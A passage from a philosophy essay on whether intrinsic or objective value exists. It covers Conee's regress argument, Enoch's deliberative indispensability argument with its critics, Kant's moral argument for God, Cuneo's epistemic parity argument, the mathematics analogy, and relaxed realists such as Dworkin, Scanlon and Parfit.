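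Now suppose the week by the sea has no value of its own either. It leads to nothing further, so its total is 0. The wages are then worth 0 + 0, and so are the work and the alarm. The whole chain is worth 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. A chain of four hundred such links would also be worth nothing.

An endless chain is harder to assess because it has no last link to start from. If no link has any value of its own, each link's total value must equal the next link's. This condition is met whether every link is worth 0 or every link is worth 10, which may be why an endless series like Taylor's or Harman's seems consistent.

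Conee gets around this by imagining a world in which nothing is good in itself, and combining all the positively worthwhile events in it that have causes into one enormous event. He suggests that we might call this event the "first cause" of instrumental value in that world. Every useful thing gets its usefulness from some part of this event, so nothing can be worth more as a means than the whole event is worth.

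The enormous event can't get any value from its effects, because any worthwhile effect is already part of it. Its parts can't add value by causing one another, because we have already counted the effects, and counting the causes as well would repeat the mistake of making the holiday worth 40. Only the parts' own values remain, and they add up to zero at most. So nothing in that world is useful in the strict sense. Therefore, if anything in our world is useful in that sense, something in it is good in itself.

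A defender of endless chains could reject this way of doing the sum and say that each link is worth 10 because the next one is. But the chain would be just as consistent if every link were worth 3, or if every link were worth −10. Nothing about the chain would make its links good rather than bad, which is a good reason to side with Conee.

### Ending the chain somewhere else

Some followers of Kant use a similar argument to show that people have absolute value. They argue that things like aspirin and motor oil are valuable because they are good for people, and that nothing would be valuable unless people were valuable in themselves. Walden's *Review of Theunissen, L. Nandi. The Value of Humanity* discusses Nandi Theunissen's 2020 attempt to make the explanation circular instead. On that view, a person is valuable because she can be good for her own life, and her life is valuable because it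 can be good for her.

Walden objects that a person and her life taken together would then seem to depend on nothing else for their value, which is what Theunissen wanted to avoid. He also imagines a machine in which each part keeps another working, and the last two keep each other working. All the parts are good for something, but the machine could still be junk. "Water does not magically appear when we install the pipes," he writes. The circle has the same problem as the endless chain. If two things are each worth what the other is worth, both could be worth 10 or nothing.

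In *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, Theunissen (2023) now thinks the chain can stop sooner. A means does need a good end, since spreading lies about an election isn't valuable just because it helps white nationalists. But spending time with works of art can enrich a person directly, by exercising her imagination and understanding. Theunissen thinks this completely explains why spending time with art is good, without having to add that the person is valuable.

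Others would continue the chain. Joseph Raz held that reading a novel is good for you because the novel is excellent, by which he meant that it is good, and not just good for someone. Theunissen, in *Against the Fundamentality of GOOD*, answers that when we appreciate a work we respond to its being tender, restrained or formally interesting, not to a further property of goodness.

If Theunissen is right, the chain could end in something that is good *for* someone but not good in Moore's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain called John. We might think that John's health is good for him, apart from anything it leads to, yet deny that it is good from a moral point of view. Even a successful regress argument shows only that some value doesn't come from the value of other things. That value could still depend on what someone wants, and believers in intrinsic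 value need to rule this out.

### Denying that anything is useful

Conee assumes at the start of his dissertation that some things are intrinsically good, and he wasn't trying to convert sceptics. His proof shows only that *if* anything is useful in the strict sense, something is good in itself. A sceptic can accept this and conclude that, since nothing is good in itself, nothing is useful in the strict sense.

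Denying that medicines and bridges are useful sounds absurd, but the sceptic can still call them useful because they help people get what they seek, as Beardsley said of health. According to Theunissen, Kant also thought that a means can have instrumental value even if its end is not good. For Fyfe, who thinks value is a relation to desires, the woman's desire for her week by the sea fully explains why the alarm is useful.

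McGinn argues in *The Constitution of Value* that views like this start a new regress. If things have value only because someone values them, we can ask whether the valuing has value. If it doesn't, McGinn finds it hard to see how it could give value to anything else. If it does, someone must value the valuing, and so on forever. But it isn't so strange for something without value to give value to other things. A diamond has a price because buyers are willing to pay for it, and their willingness doesn't need a price of its own.

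Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, claims that the argument shows only that we can't think about moral value without using the idea of intrinsic value, not that anything has intrinsic value. An error theorist can agree, because she already thinks moral thinking relies on an idea that applies to nothing.

### From a first cause to God

The first-cause argument for God has a more secure starting point than the argument about means. Almost everyone agrees that some things cause others, since we can watch a hand move a stick, but sceptics deny that anything is useful in the strict sense.

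The step to a first cause is more doubtful. A character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) says that if someone had explained each of twenty particles of matter, it would be unreasonable to then ask for the cause of all twenty. An atheist who agrees can still accept Conee's proof, because we can observe the particles whether or not anything explains the whole collection, but we can't observe that the means in an endless chain are worth 10 rather than 0.

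Even if there is a first cause, it might not be God. It might be an event with no mind behind it, or there might be several first causes. Aquinas therefore argued separately that there is only one first cause, and that it is good and knows everything.

Someone who accepts Conee's proof and thinks that some things are useful in the strict sense has a similar problem. She can conclude that something is good in itself, but not that it is happiness. The woman with the alarm stops giving reasons when she gets to happiness, but the proof would work equally well if the only thing good in itself were beauty or granite. To find out what is good in itself, we would have to go back to desire, experience or intuition.

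## The argument that deliberation requires real values

David Enoch defends real values without relying on desire, experience or intuitions about particular things. He doesn't think irreducible value facts explain anything we observe, so he rejects the explanatory demand. We believe in electrons, though nobody has ever seen one, because we need them to explain what we do see. But we have to decide how to act too, and Enoch thinks we need value facts for that. In *An argument for robust metanormative realism*, an early version of the argument, he calls being needed for decisions "just as respectable" as being needed for explanations. *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* also compares value with numbers, which cause nothing but which physicists can't do without.

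Immanuel Kant gave a similar argument for God in the eighteenth century. He thought people who try to be moral have to believe in God, although nobody can prove that God exists. Dan Baras has claimed that Enoch's defence of value also supports theism, so an atheist who accepts that defence should be able to say why she rejects Kant's argument.

### Enoch's premises

Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out Enoch's argument in four steps:

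1. If a project is intrinsically indispensable, and something is instrumentally indispensable to it, we are justified in believing that this thing exists.
2. Deliberating about what to do is intrinsically indispensable.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are instrumentally indispensable to deliberating.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

Enoch counts truths about what is valuable as normative, along with truths about what we ought to do.

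Enoch calls a project intrinsically indispensable if giving it up is not rationally acceptable. Something is instrumentally indispensable to a project if, without it, we would lose all or much of our reason to engage in the project. Scientists need sleep to do research, but sleep doesn't count, because it isn't what makes research worth doing. Casting horoscopes is pointless unless the planets influence our lives, but that doesn't justify believing that they do, because we can rationally stop casting them.

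Electrons meet these conditions indirectly. To go on looking for explanations, we need to assume that the things that appear in our best explanations probably exist. Explaining would lose its point if we gave up that assumption, but not if physicists replaced electrons with something better.

### What a person choosing a career takes for granted

Enoch's main example is a choice between a career in law and one in philosophy. Suppose a student thinks about the pay, the hours, which work she would do better and how much each would help other people. She is trying to find out which choice makes most sense, and she thinks she could get it wrong. By contrast, a shopper choosing among twenty identical boxes of cereal just picks one, because nothing favours one box over another.

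If she became convinced that nothing ever counts in favour of anything, she would have nothing to find out, and Enoch thinks she would have no more reason to deliberate than the shopper has. By continuing to deliberate, she commits herself to there being reasons, even if she has never heard of moral realism.

She might say that she is only working out which career she wants more. Enoch answers that when we deliberate, "we know our desires are merely our desires." Perhaps she wants to be a lawyer mainly to impress her father. She can notice this and ask whether wanting to impress him is any reason to spend forty years practising law. If she decides it is, she has accepted a claim about reasons as well as noticing a desire.

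A naturalist could agree with all of this, since the student needs there to be reasons but doesn't obviously need them to be irreducible. In *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's book, Faraci (2012) points out that Enoch reaches irreducible truths by rejecting the alternatives. Enoch's case against naturalism relies mostly on the intuition that normative facts are too different from natural ones to be the same thing. Naturalists who don't share this intuition can treat the argument from deliberation as support for their own view.

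### Whether desires are enough

In *Deliberation, Schmeliberation* (2014), Lenman describes planning a drive to Scotland on Christmas Day. He will get hungry, only petrol stations will be open, he dislikes their food, and there is chicken in the fridge. So he should make some sandwiches. This seems to be ordinary deliberation that doesn't depend on any irreducible truths.

Lenman invents the word "schmeliberation" for practical thinking in which we try to meet the standards set by our own desires and concerns, without caring whether any further truths support those standards. Someone who does it badly may end up in a job she hates, eating bad food. Because it can succeed or fail, schmeliberation is quite unlike picking a box of cereal, and Lenman thinks it feels exactly like deliberation.

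Lenman also denies that a life guided by desires is arbitrary in any troubling way. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on radios for no further purpose, which does seem arbitrary. But Albert, in Lenman's example, turns on the radio because he loves Bach's Mass in B minor, and enjoying great music is part of the life he wants. Albert can criticise any one of his desires in light of the others. The student might discount her wish to impress her father because she also wants to be independent of him. Enoch can say that her desires as a whole are still arbitrary. Lenman admits that we could have had different desires, but thinks we can live with that.

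Enoch anticipated this difficulty. The more he builds into the idea of deliberation, the more plausible it is that deliberation requires irreducible truths, but the easier that kind of deliberation is to give up. Lenman argues that we can't give up schmeliberation, but can do without anything more. If Enoch lost his belief in irreducible truths, he would still care about his family and about finishing his book, and he would keep making plans.

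Lenman is surely right about what Enoch would do. But Enoch claims that he would have little reason to do it, and people can do what they have little reason to do. Still, it's hard to believe that a father thinking about how to feed his children is wasting his time if there is no irreducible truth that he ought to feed them.

Hambly's *Practical Deliberation is Normative* gives a better answer to the view that desires are enough for deliberation. Only some questions can help us settle what to do. For example, a student can't choose between law school and a job in philosophy by asking what Napoleon would do. If she asks what she wants, she must think that her wants are relevant to the choice, and Hambly argues that this means taking them to be reasons.

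If Hambly is right, people who deliberate have to use the concept of a reason, or a similar one. But we can use a concept that applies to nothing. Someone trying to avoid bad luck on Friday the 13th has to think about luck, even though there may be no unlucky days. An error theorist can therefore accept Hambly's view.

Other philosophers doubt that normative truths would settle our decisions even if they existed. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that we can know what we ought to do without having settled what to do. The student might know that she ought to study law and still ask whether to do it. Hambly agrees that judging is different from deciding, since weak-willed people decide against their own judgment, but suggests that rationality may require us to intend what we believe we ought to do. Clarke-Doane could answer that this requirement is just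 another truth about what we ought to do, and that the student can still ask whether to comply with it. Clarke-Doane also suggests that we may not need normative knowledge to settle our deliberation, which challenges Enoch's third premise more directly.

### Whether believing in value is enough

The student's deliberation would go exactly the same way if there were no real reasons but she believed there were. *Robust realism* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, discusses the objection that deliberation requires only belief in normative truths, or perhaps just acting as if there were some. Enoch replies that science, too, directly requires only belief in electrons. He thinks this belief is justified because the scientific project needs it to be true.

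The handout answers that science has an independent check. If nothing like electrons existed, we would expect predictions and devices that rely on them to fail. We have no similar test for whether deliberation has led us to real values. The student may become a happy and useful lawyer, but Lenman would count that as success too.

A weaker belief might also be enough. The student needs to think that it matters which career she chooses, but she doesn't need a view about whether it would matter if nobody cared. She may not even need to be sure that anything matters. If she thought there was a one-in-ten chance that something did, deliberating would still make sense, because she would lose nothing of value by it if nothing mattered.

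### Worsnip's objection to the analogy

Worsnip grants that we can't deliberate without irreducible truths, but asks why that would justify believing in them. Enoch supports his first premise with a principle about methods of forming beliefs that he developed with Joshua Schechter. Under this principle, if we can't rationally give up a project, and would have no chance of succeeding at it without a certain method, we are justified in using that method without first showing that it works. The principle is meant to explain why we may trust our senses, our memory and inference to the best explanation.

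The argument for electrons starts from the claim that we can't rationally give up explaining things. To explain things, we have to use inference to the best explanation, so we are justified in using it, and it leads us to believe in electrons. Worsnip notices that this argument requires both the electrons and the method that leads us to believe in them to be indispensable.

For value, the corresponding method would be to infer that something exists because deliberation presupposes it. But the student choosing a career thinks about salaries and working hours, not about what her thinking presupposes. Only philosophers use the method, when they argue about whether value is real, and we can rationally give up arguing about that.

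Enoch could say instead that the indispensable method is ordinary reasoning about what to do. Worsnip replies that this might justify the student's belief that she ought to study law. Many of Enoch's opponents already think such beliefs are justified, and Enoch would still have to show that they are about irreducible truths.

Kelley (2024) argues in *Zetetic indispensability and epistemic justification* that Worsnip's condition for indispensability is too strict. On Kelley's reading, a method can be indispensable even if we could deliberate without it, provided that giving up the beliefs it produces would greatly weaken our reasons to deliberate. This avoids Worsnip's objection, but Worsnip took the stricter condition from Enoch's own statement of the principle. The weaker version is also so close to Enoch's first premise that it can give that premise little support.

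### Whether being needed is evidence of truth

McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, reject the principle itself. They describe a woman called Hallie who believes that she sounds exactly like Steve Perry, the singer of Journey, when she sings in the shower. Her friends have told her otherwise, and she could hear the difference herself if she listened. Then a demon tells her that if she stops believing it, he will torture every creature that can feel. Hallie now has an extremely good reason to keep her belief, but still no evidence for it.

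McPherson and Plunkett conclude that if a source of beliefs justifies them in the way evidence does, this must be partly because it has some connection with the truth. Tea leaves don't justify beliefs about the future because they have no connection with it. This explanation is better than saying we can live without tea leaves, since there might be someone whose life would seem meaningless without them. McPherson and Plunkett think Enoch's principle leaves out this connection with the truth.

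They support this with two more examples. Declan, an ordinary man, has never thought about whether values are real. A demon switches off his ability to deliberate, without his noticing, and then switches it back on. On Enoch's view, Declan apparently loses some of his justification for believing in real values and then gets it back, although he has learned nothing.

Marjorie has strong but misleading evidence that scientists block all her decisions before she can act on them. Deliberating would be largely pointless if her decisions had no effects. Enoch's principle therefore gives her some justification for believing that her decisions have effects, which competes with her evidence. But whether the scientists are interfering with her is an ordinary question of fact, and her need for a particular answer doesn't seem to help settle it.

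*In Defense of Deliberative Indispensability* (Lutz 2021) argues that objections like these miss the core of Enoch's argument. According to Kelley, Lutz also rejects the demand for a connection with truth. If a demon deceives someone about everything she sees, she still seems justified in trusting her eyes. McPherson and Plunkett can reply that their demand is loose enough to allow this, because she is responsibly trying to find out what is true. Someone who believes in values because she needs them to make decisions has a different kind of reason for her belief.

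If McPherson and Plunkett are right, Enoch's argument gives us at most a practical reason to believe in value. Holding the belief might be sensible or even morally important, but that would not make the belief any more likely to be true. They point out that this could leave us with an unattractive conflict, where we ought for practical reasons to believe something we have no evidence for.

One way to restore the connection with truth is to say that deliberating makes some things valuable, so that whatever we are committed to when we deliberate properly is true for that reason. Korsgaard holds a view of this general kind. But Enoch set out to defend value that does not depend on how we deliberate, and Fyfe could accept some versions of the view that it does.

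### Deliberation as part of finding things out

Kelley tries to restore the connection without making value depend on us. Suppose you want to know where to buy lion's mane mushrooms. You have to decide whether to try the farmers' market, how to get there, and what to do if an accident blocks the road. Deliberating like this is part of inquiring successfully, at least for creatures like us. If we need to believe in real values to deliberate, we also need to believe in them to inquire, and the aim of inquiry is truth.

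Kelley adds that if a method of forming beliefs were unreliable, people would eventually notice and stop relying on it. Anything that depended on the method would suffer, and few inquirers would succeed. Since many do, we have some reason to think that the methods they can't do without are reliable.

This answers part of McPherson and Plunkett's objection, but the mushrooms are on sale in the same place whether or not there are real values, so finding them confirms beliefs about the market and not about value. Kelley accepts that the argument from reliability can fail when we could not notice that a method was unreliable. Belief in robust values seems to be such a case, because if these values have no effects, being mistaken about them would cause no problems.

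### Whether we can stop deliberating

In his 2007 paper, Enoch relied on the fact that we can't help deliberating. McPherson and Plunkett explain why this wasn't enough. We can imagine creatures designed so that they can't stop pursuing a worthless project. Their inability to stop would not justify them in believing whatever the project requires. By 2011 Enoch was saying it would be irrational to give up deliberating.

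But as Faraci notes, the claim that we rationally ought to deliberate is itself normative, so Enoch may be assuming part of what he wants to prove. Faraci finds this striking because Enoch has raised a similar objection to philosophers who try to derive normative truths from what it is to be an agent. Enoch asks them why anyone ought to be an agent. His argument could still persuade someone who already believes that we rationally ought to deliberate. But if she thinks this is an irreducible truth, she has already accepted Enoch's conclusion, and if she doesn't, she may also deny that the other truths deliberation requires are irreducible.

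A sceptic can agree that people won't stop deliberating. Lenman says that giving it up would be like giving up living, but he means ordinary deliberation, which he thinks requires only desires.

### Kant's argument for believing in God

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God* gives an interpretation of Kant's argument that we can put in five steps:

1. Morality requires us to pursue the highest good, a world in which people are morally good and happy, and their happiness depends on their goodness.
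2. Morality can't require the impossible, so we must believe that we can achieve the highest good.
3. We may pursue it only by acting morally.
4. So we must believe that acting morally can bring it about.
5. Acting morally could do this only if nature favours moral action, and to believe that nature does so is to believe in a moral being who is responsible for nature.

Suppose a clerk reports that his company is selling faulty brakes, and loses his job and most of his friends. Nothing we observe suggests that he will be compensated for these losses. Kant thinks he should report the brakes anyway, because it is his duty, not for a reward. But Kant also thinks the clerk should aim at a world in which good people are happy, and that he can't rationally do so if he thinks nature is indifferent to whether anyone is good.

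Kant concludes that a moral agent ought to believe in God, not that God exists or probably exists. He doesn't claim to have found evidence.

Some critics object that we only have to come as close to the highest good as we can. Even if God doesn't exist, the clerk can still make a few people safer and happier. Kant would answer that the aim comes from reason and that we can't lower it to suit what we observe, but few philosophers today have that much confidence in reason. Kant also admitted at one point that someone could pursue the highest good while believing only that God might exist. That person is like the student who deliberates because something might matter.

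Others object that Kant's argument is wishful thinking, since the world may just be a place where good people suffer. Kant replies that the belief meets "a real need associated with reason", not an arbitrary wish. He also thinks that theoretical reasoning can't settle whether God exists, and that we have to act without knowing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that practical arguments might change how much evidence a belief needs. If you are about to replace a ceiling fan and remember that you could be electrocuted, you will want to check again that the power is off. But the danger is not evidence that the power is on or off. Even if high stakes sometimes reduced the amount of evidence we needed for a belief, we would still need some.

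### Comparing the two arguments

| | Enoch | Kant |
|---|---|---|
| The project | Deciding what to do | Pursuing the highest good |
| Why we can't give it up | It would be irrational | Morality requires it |
| What we need for it | Irreducible truths about reasons and value | A God who makes nature favour moral action |
| What might be enough instead | Desires, or the belief that something may matter | A more modest aim, or the belief that God may exist |
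| The conclusion | We are justified in believing in these truths, as we are in believing in electrons | A moral agent ought to believe in God |

Enoch's project, deliberation, is much harder to give up than Kant's project of aiming at a world where happiness depends on goodness. Even a thief has to decide which house to rob, but a woman can keep her promises and look after her parents without ever aiming at such a world. Kant, however, makes a better case that his project needs something beyond our desires. The clerk's desire for good people to be happy doesn't make the world reward them, whereas Lenman can plan his journey with nothing but desires and beliefs about sandwiches. Enoch noticed this trade-off in his own argument, between a project we can't give up and one that needs a lot to be true.

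Enoch's first premise would also strengthen Kant's conclusion. If we can't rationally give up pursuing the highest good, and the pursuit makes no sense without God, then the premise implies that we are justified in believing in God in the same way that we are justified in believing in electrons. An atheist who accepts the premise has to reject some other part of Kant's argument. She can deny, as many philosophers would, that morality requires us to pursue the highest good.

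The philosopher Peter Byrne objects more generally that practical arguments for God assume the world is likely to meet our deepest needs. He thinks this is probably false if there is no God. The atheist may find this convincing, but it also counts against Enoch's argument. If the world may not contain the God that moral people need, it may also not contain the values that people need to deliberate.

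## Whether beliefs about value need evidence of this kind

The atheists' argument against intrinsic value depends on the explanatory demand, the rule that we should believe in a kind of fact only if it helps to explain what we observe. Enoch answers that a belief can also be justified in a second way. Other philosophers question the rule itself. If they are right to reject it, the fact that intrinsic value explains nothing may not count against it. But an atheist who gives up the rule also loses one of her reasons for not believing in God.

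### Whether the rule excludes itself

The explanatory demand is that we should believe only in things that help explain our observations, but we don't seem to need the demand itself to explain anything we observe. We can explain why Harman's physicist thinks he has seen a proton by mentioning the proton, the trail and his training. Saying that he *ought* to follow the demand would add nothing to this explanation. So anyone who follows the demand apparently shouldn't believe it.

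Philosophers had already made this objection to an older rule. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that a statement has no literal meaning unless it is true by definition or some observation could count for or against it. He dismissed both theology and ethics on this ground. Critics pointed out that Ayer's rule doesn't seem to be true by definition, and that no observation counts for or against it.

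Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism*, works the objection out for Harman's argument. Pust takes Harman to rely on the principle that, apart from reports of her own judgments, a person is justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of why she makes the judgments she does. The objection then has three steps:

1. This principle is not a report of anyone's judgment.
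2. It is not part of the best explanation of why anyone makes the judgments she does.
3. So if the principle is true, nobody is justified in believing it.

Harman could dispute step 2 by finding something that the principle explains. But Pust thinks that if our standard for explanation is generous enough to let a principle about justified belief explain something, it will probably let moral principles explain something too.

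The argument doesn't show that the principle is false, since a principle could be true even if nobody had good grounds for it. But sceptics want to use the principle to persuade people, and Pust doesn't see how they could support it. They could say that it is obvious or generalise from cases where it seems right, such as phlogiston. Either way they would be treating intuitions about justified belief as evidence, which the principle doesn't allow. Harman used the second method himself in *Thought* (1973), where he consulted intuitive judgments about when people know things to find principles of reasoning.

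The philosophers Robert Cummins and William Lycan suggested to Pust that the sceptic can use the principle without trusting intuitions herself. She can tell an opponent who does trust them that the principle is intuitive, so by his own standards he should stop trusting them. Pust replies that the principle is not very intuitive once we see how much it excludes, and that anyone who trusts intuitions will have stronger ones against it. For example, most of us are at least as sure that 5 and 7 make 12 as we are that there are protons.

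Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, credits Sayre-McCord with a related point. To infer the best explanation, we must assume that some explanations are better than others, and "better" seems to be a word about value. A sceptic who relies on such inferences would then already believe in one sort of value.

She can reply that "better" may not refer to a special kind of fact here. One runner is better than another if he finishes sooner, and one explanation may similarly be better just because it assumes less and predicts more. But we can still ask why we *ought* to believe the better explanation, and Terence Cuneo thinks that a sceptic about morality can't answer.

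### Cuneo's parity argument

Cuneo's book *The Normative Web* (2007) compares moral facts with epistemic facts, which are facts about what is reasonable, justified or known. For example, if a juror decides that a man is guilty because she dislikes his face, her belief is unjustified. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Normative Web*, a review by James Lenman, gives Cuneo's argument as follows:

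1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either.
2. But there are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts too.
4. Moral realism is true if there are any moral facts.
5. So moral realism is true.

Cuneo defends premise 1 by arguing that epistemic facts share the features that make people suspicious of moral facts. Both supervene on ordinary facts, and neither fits easily into a scientific picture of the world. Neither seems to explain much, and people disagree about both.

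Both kinds of fact also seem to apply to us whatever we want. In an example Lenman adapts from Cuneo, a man always aims to believe the worst of you. One day he sees you rescue some children from a fire and can't help concluding that you are brave. His belief is justified, even though he was trying to avoid it.

In support of premise 2, Cuneo points out that if there are no epistemic facts, nobody has any reason to believe anything, including that there are no epistemic facts. This is especially awkward for the atheists' argument, because it concludes that belief in intrinsic value is *unjustified*.

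### Whether rules of belief are only means to the truth

One answer to Cuneo is that we should follow the evidence only because we want to get things right. Lenman imagines a book about which methods catch the most fish. Some highly intelligent cows read it and admire its accuracy, but have no use for it because they eat grass. Intelligent seals treat the same book as a guide to what they should do. The facts are the same for both, and they matter to the seals because seals want fish.

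Lenman thinks facts about evidence are similar. Smoke makes it more probable that there is a fire, which is an ordinary fact about smoke and fire. This matters to us because almost all of us want true beliefs, and even someone who doesn't care about truth for its own sake needs true beliefs to get other things she wants. Cuneo objects that a person with strange enough desires would then have no reason to follow the evidence. That is correct, but Fyfe would readily accept it, since he thinks all reasons for action come from desires.

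Christopher Cowie thinks that Cuneo's argument fails however we understand reasons for belief. In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), he gives the example of a departure board that lists his train at 8:25. The board is evidence about the train whatever he wants. An error theorist can agree, and still deny that he has a reason to *believe* that the train leaves at 8:25 whatever he wants. If evidence and reasons are different, she can accept that there is evidence while denying that there are such reasons, so denying premise 2 no longer looks absurd. If they are the same, a reason for belief is just a fact about what makes something more probable. Facts like that are nothing like moral duties, which casts doubt on premise 1.

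This also helps the sceptic answer the charge that she refutes herself. She can say that her view is true and that the evidence supports it, without saying that everybody ought to believe it regardless of what they want.

In *Morality and Epistemic Judgment*, Cowie defends the error theorist at book length, though he doesn't claim to show that the error theory is true. He suggests that the rules of belief are like those of etiquette or a game. If a student asks why he should follow his evidence, it is natural to answer that he will do better in life if he does, but the same answer seems to miss the point if he asks why he should be moral. Cowie also points out that we have strong evidence for many trivial truths, such as that one paving stone lies to the left of another, and no real reason to bother believing them.

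In *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, a review of the book, Cuneo and Case reply that a reason to believe something depends both on the strength of the evidence and on whether the belief would contribute to something worth having, like understanding or wisdom. They say that beliefs about paving stones usually don't. They ask us to imagine people like the passengers in the film *Wall-E*, whose machines look after them so well that they can satisfy their desires without thinking. They believe that these people would still have reason to avoid ignorance and superstition, but admit that Cowie might not share this intuition. A sceptic about intrinsic value won't share it, because the intuition amounts to saying that understanding is good whether or not anyone wants it.

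They also ask Cowie where our reasons to look after our own interests come from. If we have these reasons regardless of what we want, they are as suspect as moral reasons. If they depend on our desires, perhaps moral reasons do too, in which case moral claims can be true and the error theory is false. This is a serious difficulty for an error theorist, but not for Fyfe, who already thinks moral facts exist and depend on desires.

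Heathwood thinks that Cuneo's comparison fails, though he is a robust realist about morality and says that he doesn't welcome this result. He treats the moral and epistemic cases differently because of Moore's open question. Someone who knows that an act would produce the most pleasure can still sensibly ask whether it is right. If she knows that her evidence makes a claim very probable, it is much harder to see what she could be asking when she wonders whether she has evidence-based reason to believe it. In *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity*, Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou deny that robust realists have to choose between Moore's objection and Cuneo's argument.

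The sceptic can therefore restate the explanatory demand as a claim about probability. On this version, if we don't need a kind of thing to explain anything, it probably doesn't exist, and people who want true beliefs would do well not to believe in it. This version does not obviously refute itself. But if people followed it and stopped believing in intrinsic value, no experiment would show whether their old belief had been true.

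Descartes also offered theists a parity argument. He thought that we can be fully confident of our reasoning only if we know that God exists and would not deceive us, so an atheist who trusts her own reasoning would be relying on something she denies. The usual objection is that Descartes had to rely on his reasoning to prove that God exists. Cuneo's argument doesn't have this fault, since we can recognise a juror's prejudice without first proving anything about morality.

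### The comparison with mathematics

A rule that works for phlogiston might be wrong for mathematics. Nobody has seen the number 12, and *Ethics and observation* adds that we don't even understand what it would be like to be in causal contact with it. But Harman thinks we have indirect observational evidence for mathematics, because scientists use it in their explanations. He thinks we never seem to need purely moral assumptions in the same way.

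The philosopher Alan Baker has made one such explanation well known. Some North American cicadas emerge only every 13 or 17 years, and biologists have suggested this helps them avoid predators that also appear in cycles. If a predator that appears every six years once coincides with a 12-year cicada, it will be there every time that cicada emerges, but it will meet a 13-year cicada only once every 78 years. Part of the explanation for the cicadas' cycle is therefore that 13 is a prime number.

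But our confidence in arithmetic doesn't seem to depend on such explanations. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Hartry Field tried to show that physicists could in principle manage without numbers by restating Newton's theory of gravity without them. He concluded that we have no reason to believe in numbers. Most people would be more inclined to think that 5 and 7 make 12 however physicists state their theories.

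Mathematicians also believe many things that no scientist uses. For example, set theorists compare infinite collections far larger than any physicists need. W. V. Quine, who thought we should believe in numbers because they are indispensable to science, treated the furthest parts of set theory as recreation. His view is consistent, but it implies that a theorem could change from recreation into knowledge when an engineer finds a use for it. It is more plausible that the proof was already a good enough reason to believe the theorem.

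Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, quotes the philosopher James Rachels, who says that mathematics has proofs and that we can't discover moral facts by such familiar methods. But every proof starts from axioms, which mathematicians don't prove. A utilitarian can also derive conclusions strictly from the principle that we should maximise happiness, but her difficulty is that other people reject the principle.

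Mathematicians can accept rival axioms in a way that moral realists can't easily copy. Euclid assumed that through any point outside a line there is exactly one line parallel to it. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians worked out consistent geometries in which there are many such lines or none. They don't have to decide which geometry is true, because each can describe a different kind of space. Some philosophers extend this view to all of mathematics and hold that every consistent theory correctly describes some part of mathematical reality. If they are right, that would explain why mathematicians' beliefs are mostly true.

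Schechter explains why a robust realist can't say this about morality. Suppose some society believes that causing needless suffering is wrong except on Tuesdays. If every consistent morality were true of its own sort of wrongness, theirs would be as correct as ours. A robust realist has to say they are mistaken, so she has to explain how we came to believe the right morality rather than another.

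Giving this explanation is a different problem from the one Harman raised. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane distinguishes the challenge of justifying our beliefs about a subject from that of explaining why they are reliable, and thinks philosophers have confused the two. The usefulness of mathematics in science bears on justification but doesn't obviously bear on reliability, since a physicist who needs the number 13 still hasn't explained how human brains came to have true beliefs about it.

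Mathematics is therefore a good reason to doubt that everything we believe has to explain something, but it gives little support to belief in value. Even the sceptic needs arithmetic and logic to work out which of two explanations is better, but she can do this without any claim about what is good. Theists sometimes say that God exists necessarily, as numbers do, but the comparison gives them little support either. It would show at most that God *could* exist without explaining anything.

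### Dworkin, Scanlon and Parfit

Another way to avoid the explanatory demand is to say that it applies only to things we posit, and that we don't posit anything when we make a claim about value. The philosopher Sarah McGrath calls people who think this "relaxed" realists. They agree with robust realists that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and that its wrongness has no effects. But they don't think this commits them to the existence of something extra in the world.

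The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a view of this kind in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He joked about "morons", imaginary moral particles much like Fyfe's goodons and badons. He agreed that no such particles exist, and thought that nobody who calls torture wrong had ever supposed they did. In his view, someone who adds that torture is *really, objectively* wrong is making another moral claim, namely that torture would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. We can assess that claim by ordinary moral reasoning, for example by asking whether widespread approval would make torture hurt any less.

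Dworkin concluded that only moral arguments bear on moral truth. Someone who says that nothing is wrong is in effect saying that people may do whatever they like. Dworkin counted that as a moral position too, and thought it required moral reasons to support it. The fact that wrongness explains no observations is not a moral reason, so he considered it irrelevant.

This reasoning is too hasty. An atheist can deny that God forbids theft without saying that God permits it, and a sceptic can similarly deny that there are any moral requirements or permissions. Dworkin relied on David Hume's principle that no claim about what is the case can by itself establish what we ought to do. But the sceptic isn't trying to establish that we ought to do anything, so it is not clear that the principle applies to her.

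T. M. Scanlon develops the idea more carefully in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). He divides claims into domains, such as mathematics, science and practical reasoning, each with its own standards for settling what is true. We use arithmetic to settle whether there is a prime number between 6 and 8. Once we have found that there is, it would be odd to ask whether 7 really exists as part of the universe. In one of his examples, a driver's car will hit a pedestrian unless he turns the wheel, and that is a reason for him to turn it. Scanlon thinks we establish this by thinking carefully about reasons, and that there is no further question about whether the world contains a matching fact.

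Derek Parfit argued similarly in *On What Matters* (2011) that some claims about reasons are true in the strongest sense but have "no ontological implications", meaning that nothing extra has to exist for them to be true. He thought that there are reasons and prime numbers, but not in the sense in which there are stones. Critics find this other sense of "there are" hard to understand. Parfit still has to explain how our beliefs about reasons came to be true, because Street's argument applies whether or not those truths involve extra entities.

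### Whether astrologers could say the same

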